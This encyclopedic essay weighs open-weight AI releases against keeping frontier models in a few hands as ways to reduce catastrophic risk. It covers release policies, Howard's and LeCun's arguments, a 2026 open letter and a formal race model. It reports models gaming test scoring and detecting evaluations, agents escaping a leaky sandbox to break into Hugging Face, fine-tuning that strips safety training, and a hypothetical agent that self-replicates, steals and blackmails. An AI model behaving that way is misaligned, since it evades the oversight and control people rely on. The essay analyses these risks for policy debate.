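# Open-source AI or concentrated control as ways to reduce catastrophic risk

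## Open weights, closed models and the two dangers being weighed

The dispute over open-source artificial intelligence is about whether anyone should be able to download the most capable AI models, or whether a small number of companies should run them on their own computers and sell access. Much of the everyday argument concerns price, competition and research. A narrower argument concerns catastrophe, and people who take that possibility seriously are on both sides. Some are most afraid of what criminals, hostile states or the AI systems themselves might do once powerful models are everywhere, while others are most afraid of a world in which only a handful of firms or governments have such models.

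### What a developer releases

A modern AI model consists mainly of weights (also called parameters), which are billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers to questions. Training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at a given time, takes enormous computing power. Running the finished model takes far less, so someone who has the weights can use the model without the computing power needed to train it.

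CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, calls a model open if its weights are online and anyone with the skill and hardware can download it, run it and fine-tune it (train it a little further on their own data), which is what "open weights" means. "Open-source AI" is a stricter term. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. It requires the weights, the code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a roughly equivalent system, all on terms that leave people free to use, change and share the system.

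Many models called open source fall short of this. CSET does not count Meta's Llama 2 as open source because of its licence. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, quotes a clause that the Chinese company Moonshot AI attached to its Kimi K2 model, requiring any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name prominently. The terms in Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) let "many developers", but not all, use that model for free. According to The Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026), there is no single accepted definition of an "open" model. In arguments about catastrophe, most people use "open source" to mean open weights. Usually this does no harm, since the weights are what a terrorist or a small company would want. It matters more when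 someone claims that outsiders can inspect an open model, because they can learn much less from the weights without the training data.

A closed model is one whose weights stay with the developer. Other people use it through a chat website or an API, which lets their own programs send requests to the model, though some closed models are available only to the developer's staff. A model offered as a service can still be open. Half a dozen hosting companies rent out Muse Spark Open by the request, for example, and customers refused by one host can go to another or download the weights and run the model themselves.

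"Anyone" in the definition of open weights means anyone who owns suitable hardware or can pay for it, and some models need a lot of memory. Meta advertises Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, as the first model of its class to work on a desktop, by which it means two Apple computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. Moonshot's later model, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 terabytes, more than those two computers can hold in memory together.

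### What the developer gives up

When a model runs as a service, every request passes through computers that the developer controls. The developer can record and screen requests, suspend a customer who seems to be planning a crime, fix a newly found weakness for all users at once, or take the model offline. The developer can do none of this with a downloaded copy, which does not include the service's filters. The copy does keep the model's trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests, but whoever holds the weights can try to remove it by fine-tuning.

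The Chinese developer DeepSeek built this difference into a policy it published on 3 December 2026. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) reports that DeepSeek now approves hosted access and the release of weights separately. It plans to test candidates for download with the service's protections switched off, because people who download a model get it without them. A model may therefore be approved for hosted access but not for download. According to Inc. Russia, the strictest of the policy's three levels covers models that match or surpass the leading closed systems in at least one dangerous area. DeepSeek must show a sufficient margin of safety before it publishes the weights of these models.

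Release is also irreversible. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers only. Within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum, and Meta's requests that websites take copies down did not restore its control of the model. A developer can publish an improved version later, but it cannot make anyone install it or delete the old one. A closed model, by contrast, can become open at any time, through a decision or a theft.

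Both camps agree on what happens once weights are released. The companies that signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter defending open models, concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the closed Claude models, lists the same facts among his reasons for worry. The camps disagree about how much harm these facts lead to, and how much would come from keeping weights closed.

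### The dangers on each side

The plainest danger is misuse, in which people use an AI system to do deliberate harm. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the use of AI-generated material for fraud and blackmail as well documented, though they found little systematic data on how common or severe it is. On catastrophic misuse, they note that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. The relevant quantity for a given release is its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible.

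An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend, which can happen even if nobody means harm. A small example is a model that exploits a loophole in a test's scoring to earn marks without doing the task. Bengio and colleagues report that such behaviour has become more common, and that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which makes it harder to find out before deployment how they will behave.

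Loss of control is the extreme case, in which no person can correct or stop what AI systems do. An example would be an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks by itself using software tools) that copies itself to rented servers in several countries and keeps working after its operator shuts down the original.

Concentrated power means that a few people, companies or states hold AI capabilities that others cannot check. Amodei's example is an authoritarian government that trains a model in secret and gives it only to its army, for drones, and its security ministry, for surveillance. Signatories of the open letter are instead concerned with the "few providers" of closed models. If concentrated power became practically impossible to reverse, the result would be lasting rule by a few, which some writers consider a catastrophe comparable to the others.

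Supporters of the open route would release powerful models widely and regulate what people do with them. They accept a higher chance of misuse and of harm from misaligned systems in the hope of avoiding lasting rule by a few. Supporters of the restricted route would keep the most powerful models with a few supervised developers, accepting more concentrated power in the hope of avoiding catastrophic misuse and loss of control.

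Some people on both sides would reject that description. Many defenders of open weights deny that they accept any extra danger, because they expect openness to make AI safer. Amodei fears the power of authoritarian states more than misuse, and Anthropic says that it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models. The description therefore states the danger each route would carry if its critics were right about the facts.

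### How the trade was first stated

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory founded on openness. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever (2015), in *Introducing OpenAI*, wrote that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and be distributed as broadly and evenly as possible. Two other founders, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, gave the journalist Steven Levy the strategic reason for openness that same month. Musk said the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, because then no small group could have a superpower that everyone else lacked. Levy asked whether this would also arm a villain. Altman answered that most people are good, and that many AIs in many hands would stop the occasional bad actor.

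Altman's answer depends on whether a capability that everyone has helps attackers or defenders more, which writers on security call the offence-defence balance. He assumed that well-meaning people would prevail because they outnumber attackers. That may be true for some kinds of attack, but in others a single attacker could succeed however many well-meaning people have the same capability.

Within days of OpenAI's launch, the blogger Scott Alexander (2015) weighed the plan's benefit against its danger in *Should AI Be Open?* He argued that if AI improves slowly and stays easy to control, openness prevents anyone from dominating others through sole possession of the only powerful AI. But he also argued that openness lets the most careless person in the world set the pace, because everyone has the latest designs and somebody will always use them without precautions. Musk received the essay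 by email, and in January 2016 Sutskever replied to its argument in a message that OpenAI made public eight years later. Sutskever accepted the argument, writing that it would make sense to be less open as the laboratory came closer to building powerful AI. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should share the benefits of AI, and that it was acceptable not to share the science. Musk agreed, so within a month or so of the launch, OpenAI's founders had conceded that their case for openness might stop applying.

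*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017), gave the first extended academic analysis of the subject. Bostrom noted that a laboratory can be open about its source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities or goals, and that these have different effects. He expected more openness to be mostly good for society in the short run, since more people can use what already exists. For the longer run, he considered two problems: how to build an advanced AI that does what its makers intend, and how to ensure that those who have it use it for the good of all.

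Bostrom thought that openness could help with the problem of use by lowering the chance that a small group monopolises the benefits of AI. He was more worried about its effect on the problem of building AI safely. A laboratory that is a year ahead of its nearest rival can spend some months on tests and safeguards, or simply stop for a while, and still finish first. If it publishes its code and methods as it goes, its rivals can quickly catch up to each advance, its lead shrinks to weeks, and any safety measure that takes time or reduces performance may lose it the race. Openness therefore spreads influence but also makes it harder for anyone to pause. Bostrom made an exception for openness about safety techniques and goals, which he expected to help with both problems.

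He also argued that whether openness is desirable depends on whom one wants to benefit. Openness probably speeds up AI, so people alive now might gain cures and wealth that would otherwise come too late for them. Someone who gives equal weight to all future generations cares much less about a delay of some years than about whether the transition to advanced AI goes well at all.

Bostrom's paper analyses incentives and contains no measurements of actual races. It also appeared before trained weights became the main asset, and its central worry is about published code and science. Rivals learn less from published weights than from the full method for building a model, but they still benefit. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* reports that many Chinese laboratories at first built their models on Meta's open-weight Llama and its architecture. Rivals can also gain from closed models through distillation,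 which means training one model on the outputs of another. Bostrom's argument therefore applies to open weights in a weakened form, and the race could tighten in part as he feared even without them.

OpenAI became less open, much as Sutskever had predicted. In its April 2018 charter, the company said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. In June 2020 it offered GPT-3 only as a service. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety. Sutskever told The Verge that month that the company had been wrong to share so much. Outsiders cannot tell how much of this change was due to safety concerns and how much to commercial interest, because a company that sells access to a model has reason to keep the weights private whatever it believes about the danger.

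### From GPT-2 to Muse Spark Open

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, in February 2019 and at first released only its smallest version. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, a procedure called staged release. Meta released Llama in February 2023 under restrictions that a leak undid, then made Llama 2 available for nearly everyone to download in July 2023.

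In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems in steps before it answers, under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use and modification. Moonshot's Kimi K2 followed in July 2025. On 5 August 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first language models with open weights since GPT-2. Meta took the opposite approach for a time, launching Muse Spark as a proprietary model on 8 April 2026 (Ars Technica, *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark*, 2026).

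In July 2026, Moonshot presented Kimi K3 and promised to release its weights by the end of the month. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, K3's debut triggered the open letter, which appeared on Friday 24 July. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend. On Monday 27 July, Moonshot released the K3 weights and Amodei published Anthropic's answer to the letter. By 3 August, Anthropic had not signed, while more than 270 companies and organisations had, by Microsoft's count.

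On 10 August, Fortune (2026) reported that Meta planned to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026.

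## The case for open AI and light regulation

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the machine-learning teaching group fast.ai, made the fullest argument that restricting AI could itself cause a catastrophe. His *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) replied to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable models and possibly a licence to develop them. Howard supposed that AI might become the most powerful technology in history, and concluded that licensing could then make things much worse.

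### Howard's argument, step by step

1. A general-purpose model resembles a computer or a pen. Nobody can guarantee that it will never do harm, just as nobody can build a computer that refuses to send a blackmail threat.
2. A regulator who insists on a guarantee must therefore keep people away from the model itself. The public gets a narrow service, such as a filtered chat window, and only the developer's staff have the full model.
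3. Full access is worth far more than the service. Those who have it can fine-tune the model, study its inner workings and change its weights. If most people get their information through the model, its owners can also shape what people believe.
4. Everyone who wants money or power now wants full access. Some will steal the weights or bribe an employee. Large companies and states will train their own models, at a cost that Howard put at about $100 million in 2023. Others will work their way into senior posts at the companies and government departments in charge.
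5. People with full access use AI to build better AI, so their lead grows with each generation.
6. Howard believes that, historically, only violence has undone very large differences in wealth and power. He fears that AI and the surveillance needed to control it could make even violence useless, and then the gap is permanent.

The first step is true, but it sets a standard that regulators rarely apply. A rule that cut the number of people able to misuse a dangerous model from millions to hundreds might be worth having even if it guaranteed nothing. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, compares a model's imperfect safeguards to locking a pistol in a cabinet instead of leaving it on the table. Howard can accept this and keep most of his argument, because any restriction strong enough to matter will give people with access an advantage over people without it, and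 the remaining steps follow from that advantage.

The fourth step has more problems. Howard says that thieves can copy weights easily and that hundreds of companies could afford to train a model. He says those who would end up with full access include organised crime, governments and anyone who finds the weights on a hidden website. It is hard to see how so many people could all belong to a small group that rules everyone else.

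Howard is perhaps best read as offering a dilemma. If control works, a few companies and governments hold the most powerful technology in the world. If it fails, the rich and the unscrupulous hold it too, while everyone who obeys the law goes without. Only the first outcome leads naturally to lasting rule by a few, so the fifth and sixth steps depend on control working rather well. But elsewhere in the essay, Howard calls the attempt at control pointless and ineffective.

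### Openness as a risk worth taking

Howard acknowledges that openness is risky, but he asks society to take once more "the risk of believing in the power and good of humanity and society". He writes that for most of history, elites kept education and political power to themselves because they thought sharing them was dangerous. Enlightenment thinkers asked what would happen if everyone went to school and voted. Opponents such as the French philosopher Joseph de Maistre replied that people are too wicked to be free, and Howard thinks the results have proved them wrong. He wants to ask the same question about "the full power of AI".

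The comparison supports one part of his case well. People in charge have often underestimated ordinary people, and a regulator who assumes that the typical user of a powerful model will abuse it is probably repeating the mistake. However, the worry about open weights mostly concerns very unusual users. One malicious voter among a million changes almost nothing, because the outcome depends on the total vote and the next election can reverse it. If one person in a million uses a model to make a dangerous virus, the good behaviour of the others does not reduce the harm. Education is a closer parallel than the vote, since chemistry courses teach a few people things they later use to hurt others. Societies accepted that, but they also restricted who can buy explosives.

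At an online seminar in 2023, a lead author of the licensing white paper asked Howard whether he would still want an AI system to be open if it turned out to be more like an atom bomb than like the vote. According to the author's later account in a forum discussion, Howard answered that AI is not like an atomic bomb. The author thought this was a perfectly reasonable belief, but complained that the answer offered no policy in case the belief is false, and ignored how much people disagree about which systems will resemble bombs.

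The same author rejected Howard's charge that the white paper had overlooked concentrated power. The author said that page 31 acknowledges each of his main points and that several of the paper's writers had previously published on the danger of centralised power. The author granted that the paper should have discussed the subject more, but still thought there was a good case for some licensing. Another participant answered that a mention on page 31 is not enough for someone who thinks such a paper should be mainly about centralisation. That seems to explain why Howard was angry, but it does not help with the question about the bomb.

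### The branch that two cases leave out

Howard considers two possible futures. In the first, AI stops improving before it can threaten society. Licensing is then unnecessary, and a few companies may capture a fairly valuable market, which he considers a shame but tolerable. In the second, AI becomes by far the most powerful force in human history, and licensing concentrates it in a few hands. Licensing looks like a mistake either way, because it does a little harm in the first case and enormous harm in the second.

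Howard's argument is not yet a reason to reject licensing, because it only covers what happens with licensing. He also needs to say what happens without it. If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, anyone could then use it. That might go well, but someone might use it for an attack that nobody can stop, or widely copied systems might pursue aims that nobody intended, and nobody could recall them. A person who fears these outcomes more than rule by a few could accept everything Howard says about licensing and still want it.

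Howard answers this elsewhere in the essay. He says some people will use open models to hurt others, but most will use them to create and to protect. Experts on cybersecurity and biological weapons could use the full power of AI, and anyone could use their work. Howard finds this much safer than leaving protection to a handful of people at a company that has to make a profit. Altman gave Levy a similar answer in 2015, and both answers depend on the offence-defence balance. Howard adds that defence benefits from variety as well as numbers, since outsiders notice things that a company's own staff miss.

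The answer is about misuse, and it works less well for misalignment. A misaligned system can do harm even when its user means well, so it does not help much that most people do. It would help more if they noticed the problem and were willing to switch off a system they otherwise find useful. Howard says little about this danger. He writes that a model only calculates numbers and does nothing until someone connects it to something, and infers that developing one harms nobody.

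About six weeks earlier, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, accepted that progress in AI was perhaps making it more likely that some future system would go rogue and wipe out humanity. But they expected a "rogue human" with AI's help to be capable of the same harms much earlier, and they thought the greatest risks come from people who use technology to accumulate wealth and power. The point about rogue humans is in tension with Howard's later defence of openness, because a company can cut off a rogue human who uses its service but not one who has downloaded the weights.

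Howard also appeals to caution, citing the medical principle of doing no harm and warning that bad rules can take decades to undo once somebody profits from them. In 2023 he thought society had time to learn before regulating, and he quoted an estimate that put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1 per cent. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* warns that precaution has drawbacks too, because it leaves everyone dependent on a few firms, and recommends openness by default while governments manage the uncertain risks. But developers cannot take back published weights either. If a bad law and a bad release are both hard to reverse, caution alone is not a reason to risk one rather than the other. The argument for waiting also weakens if transformative AI is closer.

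### Regulating use instead of development

Howard proposes regulating how people use AI rather than how they develop it. Regulating development would mean that a company needs approval before it trains or releases a powerful model. Howard would instead let anyone train and release models, with legal duties beginning when somebody puts one to use, for example in a hospital. The duties he suggests are mainly liability, disclosure and the protection of sensitive infrastructure.

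Liability means whoever does harm with a model is legally responsible for it, while its developers are responsible only if they were negligent or contributed clearly and directly, which is how the law treats most tools. Disclosure means anyone who connects an AI system to sensitive infrastructure must report it, and some connections must first pass a safety audit. Howard also wants developers to publish how they built their models and datasets, much as food companies print nutrition labels. Hardening infrastructure means making likely targets harder to attack. If criminals could use a benchtop DNA printer to make a dangerous pathogen, governments should secure DNA printers. Howard admits this would be a big job, though a smaller and less invasive one than restricting all the world's computers.

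One objection is that liability only deters people who expect to be caught and have something to lose. It does not deter an attacker who is anonymous or prepared to die, or a misaligned AI system. With a closed model, the victim at least knows whom to approach. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, Hugging Face turned to OpenAI for a settlement. If a stranger had run the same agents from downloaded weights, Hugging Face might never have learned who was responsible. Artzi counts having a liable party among the advantages of closed models.

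Defenders of Howard's approach can reply that misaligned systems still have operators, who will monitor them more carefully for fear of lawsuits. This is more true of a bank or a hospital than of a small operator who could not pay for a catastrophe anyway. The better reply is that hardening does not depend on deterring anyone. A DNA printer that blocks pathogens blocks them for every user, whether or not the police could find that user.

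How much hardening helps depends on the type of attack. It should work best where every attacker needs one of a few physical things, such as specialised laboratory equipment. Fraud and blackmail require nothing like that, and software attacks have countless possible targets, many of which nobody maintains. Howard argues that AI can help find weak points in advance, since an AI that cannot find a weak point cannot exploit it either. However, defenders have to find and repair every weak point, which may take years, while an attacker needs to find only one. The licensing white paper accepts that rules for particular sectors are valuable but says they will probably leave some severe risks unaddressed. Howard complains, with some justification, that the paper does not examine how many. He does not examine this either, nor does he say whether the hardening should be finished before the most dangerous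 models become public.

### Whether licensing protects the companies already ahead

Even people who don't fear lasting rule by a few may worry about competition. Under the scheme that Howard criticised, a newcomer would need a licensing board's permission before developing a model as good as the best existing ones. He expected the leading companies to gain influence over that board, leading to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. In 2024 Chatham House, a British institute for international affairs, similarly warned that concentrated power is a fundamental risk of AI in its own right. It wants governments to make decentralisation a policy goal comparable to breaking up monopolies.

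David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, accuses Anthropic of using fear of AI to win strict rules that it alone can easily meet, eliminating start-ups and open models (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). In August 2026 he called the regulator he expected to result a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. He predicted that models would wait in long queues for approval while China carried on without the same constraints. According to Sacks, Anthropic's Amodei believes that frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", whereas Sacks and his allies believe it is "too powerful to centralize".

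Amodei replied that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller competitors. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below certain revenue or training-spending thresholds, or apply only to the most advanced models. Kahn adds that regulated industries can remain competitive. He notes that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety and labour rules, but concedes that large chains probably find compliance easier.

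Sacks's claim about motive is hard to test, because a company that sincerely fears AI and one that wants protection from rivals could support the same law. The effects of a particular rule are easier to assess. Exemptions protect start-ups that build on other people's models or train modest ones of their own, but a company trying to catch up with the leaders will cross the threshold on the way and lose that protection. Such companies matter most if the aim is to break up concentrated power.

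Exempting small companies would not solve a further problem for open frontier models. Howard points out that an open model could never offer the same safety guarantee as a closed one, even if the two were trained identically, because anyone can fine-tune the open model afterwards. A rule requiring such a guarantee at the frontier would therefore ban open frontier models in practice. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that American rules of this type would favour closed systems at home and cede leadership in open ones to other countries. Amodei says he wants "rules of the road" that leave room for open weights while addressing the specific risks they bring. Whether a rule does leave room depends on what a developer has to show before release, and a low enough standard would satisfy Howard but do little about the danger.

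### Who is gambling

Supporters of open AI disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. Some grant that misaligned or misused AI could, and accept that danger in order to spread power. Others doubt the danger exists, so they don't believe they are taking that risk. If they are wrong, they will have exposed everyone to the same danger through a factual mistake, and the way to argue with them is to present evidence about AI.

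Howard comes closest to the first group because he uses the word "risk" and reasons from the assumption that AI becomes powerful enough to threaten society. But he doesn't fit it fully, since he expects openness to make people safer overall. It is hard to find a prominent defender of open weights who says outright that open weights will make disaster from misaligned AI more likely and that the benefits justify the added risk.

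Yann LeCun belongs to the second group. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. In a 2024 interview with TIME, he called the claim that AI threatens human existence "preposterous" and said it is a fallacy to think that an intelligent system will want to take control. He argued that some humans want to dominate others because they evolved as a social species with hierarchies, and that orangutans, which are not social, have no such drive. People will set the goals of AI systems, he said, and would be stupid to include domination among them.

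This answers the claim that an AI system will enjoy power, but few people who worry about AI seeking power would defend that claim. They think that a system with another goal may acquire resources or resist being switched off because doing so helps it reach that goal, just as someone who doesn't care about money may still need some to travel. LeCun would have to show that people can reliably build systems that do not behave like this. He expects this to be a long and arduous process, in which engineers gradually make systems more powerful and safer at the same time.

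LeCun's answer to misuse was "my good AI against your bad AI". He argued that openness speeds up progress, so bad actors always trail good ones. But if a developer publishes its best model, good and bad actors get the same weights on the same day. The good ones can still have more computing power, more expertise and the law on their side, which may be enough. The interviewer argued that police and armies keep order partly because nobody else has comparable force. LeCun replied that Americans can buy guns anywhere.

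He also argued that the models of the day were too weak to do more than repeat what anyone could find with a search engine, but said that for future systems people would need to weigh the risks against the benefits. In a 2026 keynote at the United Nations' Open Source Week, which Belshaw (2026) transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI*, he allowed that language models can invent new things "a little bit" in coding and mathematics, but he still considered the dangers widely overstated. He worried more that a few American and Chinese companies would come to supply most people's information through closed assistants, and he compared limiting access to AI with limiting the printing press in the fifteenth century.

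The attack on Hugging Face did not change LeCun's mind. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports him saying that OpenAI's agents had done exactly what they were asked to do and that the incident was "totally preventable". He blamed the sandboxes, the sealed computing environments meant to contain the agents, which he called "leaky and horribly designed". He may be right about the cause, but this is a strange argument for open weights, because if one of the richest laboratories in the world cannot build a sound sandbox, many people who download a similar model will not build one either.

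LeCun has a financial stake in part of this argument. According to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026), his company AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion on the premise that language models are the wrong starting point for human-level AI, and Nvidia is among its investors. He doubted language models before the company existed, however. Even if he were right, that would not settle the matter, because someone could think that human-level AI is decades away and still worry about what criminals will do with models that write software well.

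### The open letter of July 2026

The companies that signed the open letter published by Microsoft admit that open weights carry risks, but say that openness may be one of the most important paths to safety, in which case there would be no need to give up one for the other.

Their first reason is that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites the attack on Hugging Face as a case where the flexibility of open models helped to work out what was happening. Its account is careless, since it names Anthropic's Claude as the attacker. Defenders can also rent closed models, so the argument is strongest where a closed service would refuse a legitimate request because it looks like an attack, or where a defender cannot send sensitive data to another company.

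The letter's other safety argument is that closed models can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. With open weights, many researchers can examine a model and develop safeguards for it, as programmers do with open-source software. This is a good argument for being able to study models, but the comparison with software is weaker for repairs. Nearly everyone who runs an open-source web server wants the corrected version when somebody finds a flaw, whereas people who want a model's help to make a weapon will keep the version that provides it.

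The letter argues that open weights create competition among model developers and among suppliers of cloud computing, chips and applications, which lowers prices and spreads the gains from AI more widely. Customers can adapt a model to their own work and avoid depending on one supplier. The signatories ask policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They do not discuss misaligned systems or loss of control.

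Most of the signatories would gain from what they recommend. Nvidia sells chips, and Artzi observes that it benefits when many companies train and run models and none is strong enough to design its own chips. Cloud companies such as CoreWeave and Together AI rent out the computers on which customers run open models. Investors such as Andreessen Horowitz own shares in start-ups that would rather not pay what frontier models cost. Google and OpenAI also signed, although they sell closed models, but signing committed them to nothing. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, says he deliberately leaves Google out of his discussion. The other side has interests too, since free models of similar quality threaten the valuations of companies like Anthropic. Interested parties can still have good arguments, but the number of signatures is not much evidence about safety when so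 many signatories would have signed for commercial reasons alone.

### The argument from dissidents

Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, defends open weights as a protection for dissidents. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy, late 2026), he imagines a dissident in Iran, India or Thailand who needs AI to plan a protest by morning. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read her questions, a government can demand them from the company, and a spy or rogue employee can steal them. She may not be able to use the service at all, since closed models generally require a credit card from a bank the company trusts. If she runs an open model on her own machine, nobody else sees what she asks.

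Even in a democracy, an AI company can be forced to hand over its records of users' conversations. Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* reports that a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI in January 2026 to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to news organisations suing it. OpenAI could comply because the conversations were on its servers. The stakes are higher for people under authoritarian rule. Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance* (2026) reports that a 15-year-old in Russia was given 70 hours of compulsory labour for writing "Navalny" on a bus stop in a district under surveillance.

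Gladstein accuses the top American AI companies of opposing open weights, which is too sweeping given that Google, Meta and OpenAI signed the July letter. His argument has other complications. As of July 2026, according to the Atlantic Council, the strongest open models since 2025 had come from Chinese laboratories. Global Voices notes that these models carry the Communist Party's censorship and will not answer questions about the Tiananmen Square protests. A skilled user could probably train much of the censorship out, but a dissident working alone is unlikely to. Authoritarian governments can download open models too. Gladstein acknowledges that they already use AI for surveillance, and he concludes that their opponents need it too.

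It is less clear that the dissident needs the *most capable* models to be open, which is the main issue in the dispute about catastrophe. A rule that kept only frontier models closed would leave her with everything below the frontier. Gladstein might answer that this puts her permanently behind a government with better models, but she could not run the largest models at home anyway. He concedes that models small enough for a phone are too weak to power the assistants that activists need. According to the Atlantic Council, laptops due on sale in the autumn of 2026 could run models of about 120 billion parameters, less than a sixth the size of Muse Spark Open. To use anything much larger, she would probably have to rent it from a hosting company, and a server would again hold a copy of her questions.

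## The case for keeping the most powerful AI in few hands

Howard's defence of openness relies on most people being decent. Supporters of restricting access can agree that most people are decent and still object, because they think one person who isn't may be enough to cause a catastrophe. If they are right, it matters how many people have a dangerous system, whether anyone can take it back from them, and whether its developers can slow down when they need to.

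### Why the number of holders matters

Suppose each holder of a dangerous model has a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing a catastrophe with it, through malice or carelessness. With a hundred holders, the yearly chance of a catastrophe is one in ten thousand. With a million holders, it is about 63 per cent, even though the average holder is no more dangerous.

The same reasoning applies to loss of control. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a single person could cause it by releasing a capable AI agent without safeguards. The paper mentions ChaosGPT, an agent instructed to cause harm. ChaosGPT achieved nothing, but the paper suggests that a much more capable agent, told to survive and spread, might steal money, copy itself to scattered data centres and blackmail people who got in its way.

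The calculation assumes that holders cannot stop one another, though Altman, LeCun and Howard expect them to do so. It also treats all holders as equally dangerous, though a company that can run a million copies of the best model could do far more damage than someone running one copy. A hundred large holders may therefore be more dangerous than the calculation suggests.

According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*, AI laboratories know from their usage data that people already try to use closed models for cyber or biological attacks. But the laboratory can at least notice the attempt and close the account.

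The tests a developer runs before releasing a model may be a poor guide to how downloaded copies behave. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that these tests cover only the original model. After the release, other people fine-tune it, merge it with other models or build it into agents, and nobody has to test the results. The paper cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a large version of Llama 2 for less than $200 of computing power. Toh and Jain conclude that a developer considering release should test whether the safeguards survive a deliberate attempt to remove them.

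Finally, a government can send inspectors to five companies much more easily than to five thousand. Five chief executives can also meet and agree to delay their next models, but each has a reason to break the agreement.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem as a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *µ*. The team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

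A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number *µ* measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. If *µ* is large, the teams usually differ so much in skill that skimping on safety rarely changes the winner.

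The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* to the team and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*, so it gains *εse*/*µ* by skimping. It also pays a price, because its AI is now more likely to fail if it was going to win anyway, and this costs it *ε*/*n*. The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

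*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

or at complete safety if *µ* is at least as large as *en*.

Adding teams makes this worse because each team is less likely to win, and a team that will probably lose gives up little by being reckless. With *µ* = 1 and full enmity (*e* = 1), two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 per cent. If enmity is only 0.5, two teams take full precautions, but with five teams the chance of disaster is still 60 per cent. No team gains by being careful alone, even though every team would be better off if all were careful.

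Teams may also know something about their own or other teams' capabilities. If each knows only its own, the weaker teams take the most risk, since a strong team expects to win without it. If all capabilities are public, the leader only has to stay ahead of the second team, and its safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. A close race is therefore dangerous even if both leaders are very skilled. With full enmity and *µ* = 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

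| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

In the model, disaster is always least likely when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Whether it is worse for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the parameters. Knowing everyone's can be safer when skill matters little (low *µ*) and enmity (*e*) is low. Adding teams does not always add danger. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, a larger field makes it more likely that the winner is very skilled and had no reason to skimp on safety. With *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 4, for example, the chance of disaster is about 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five.

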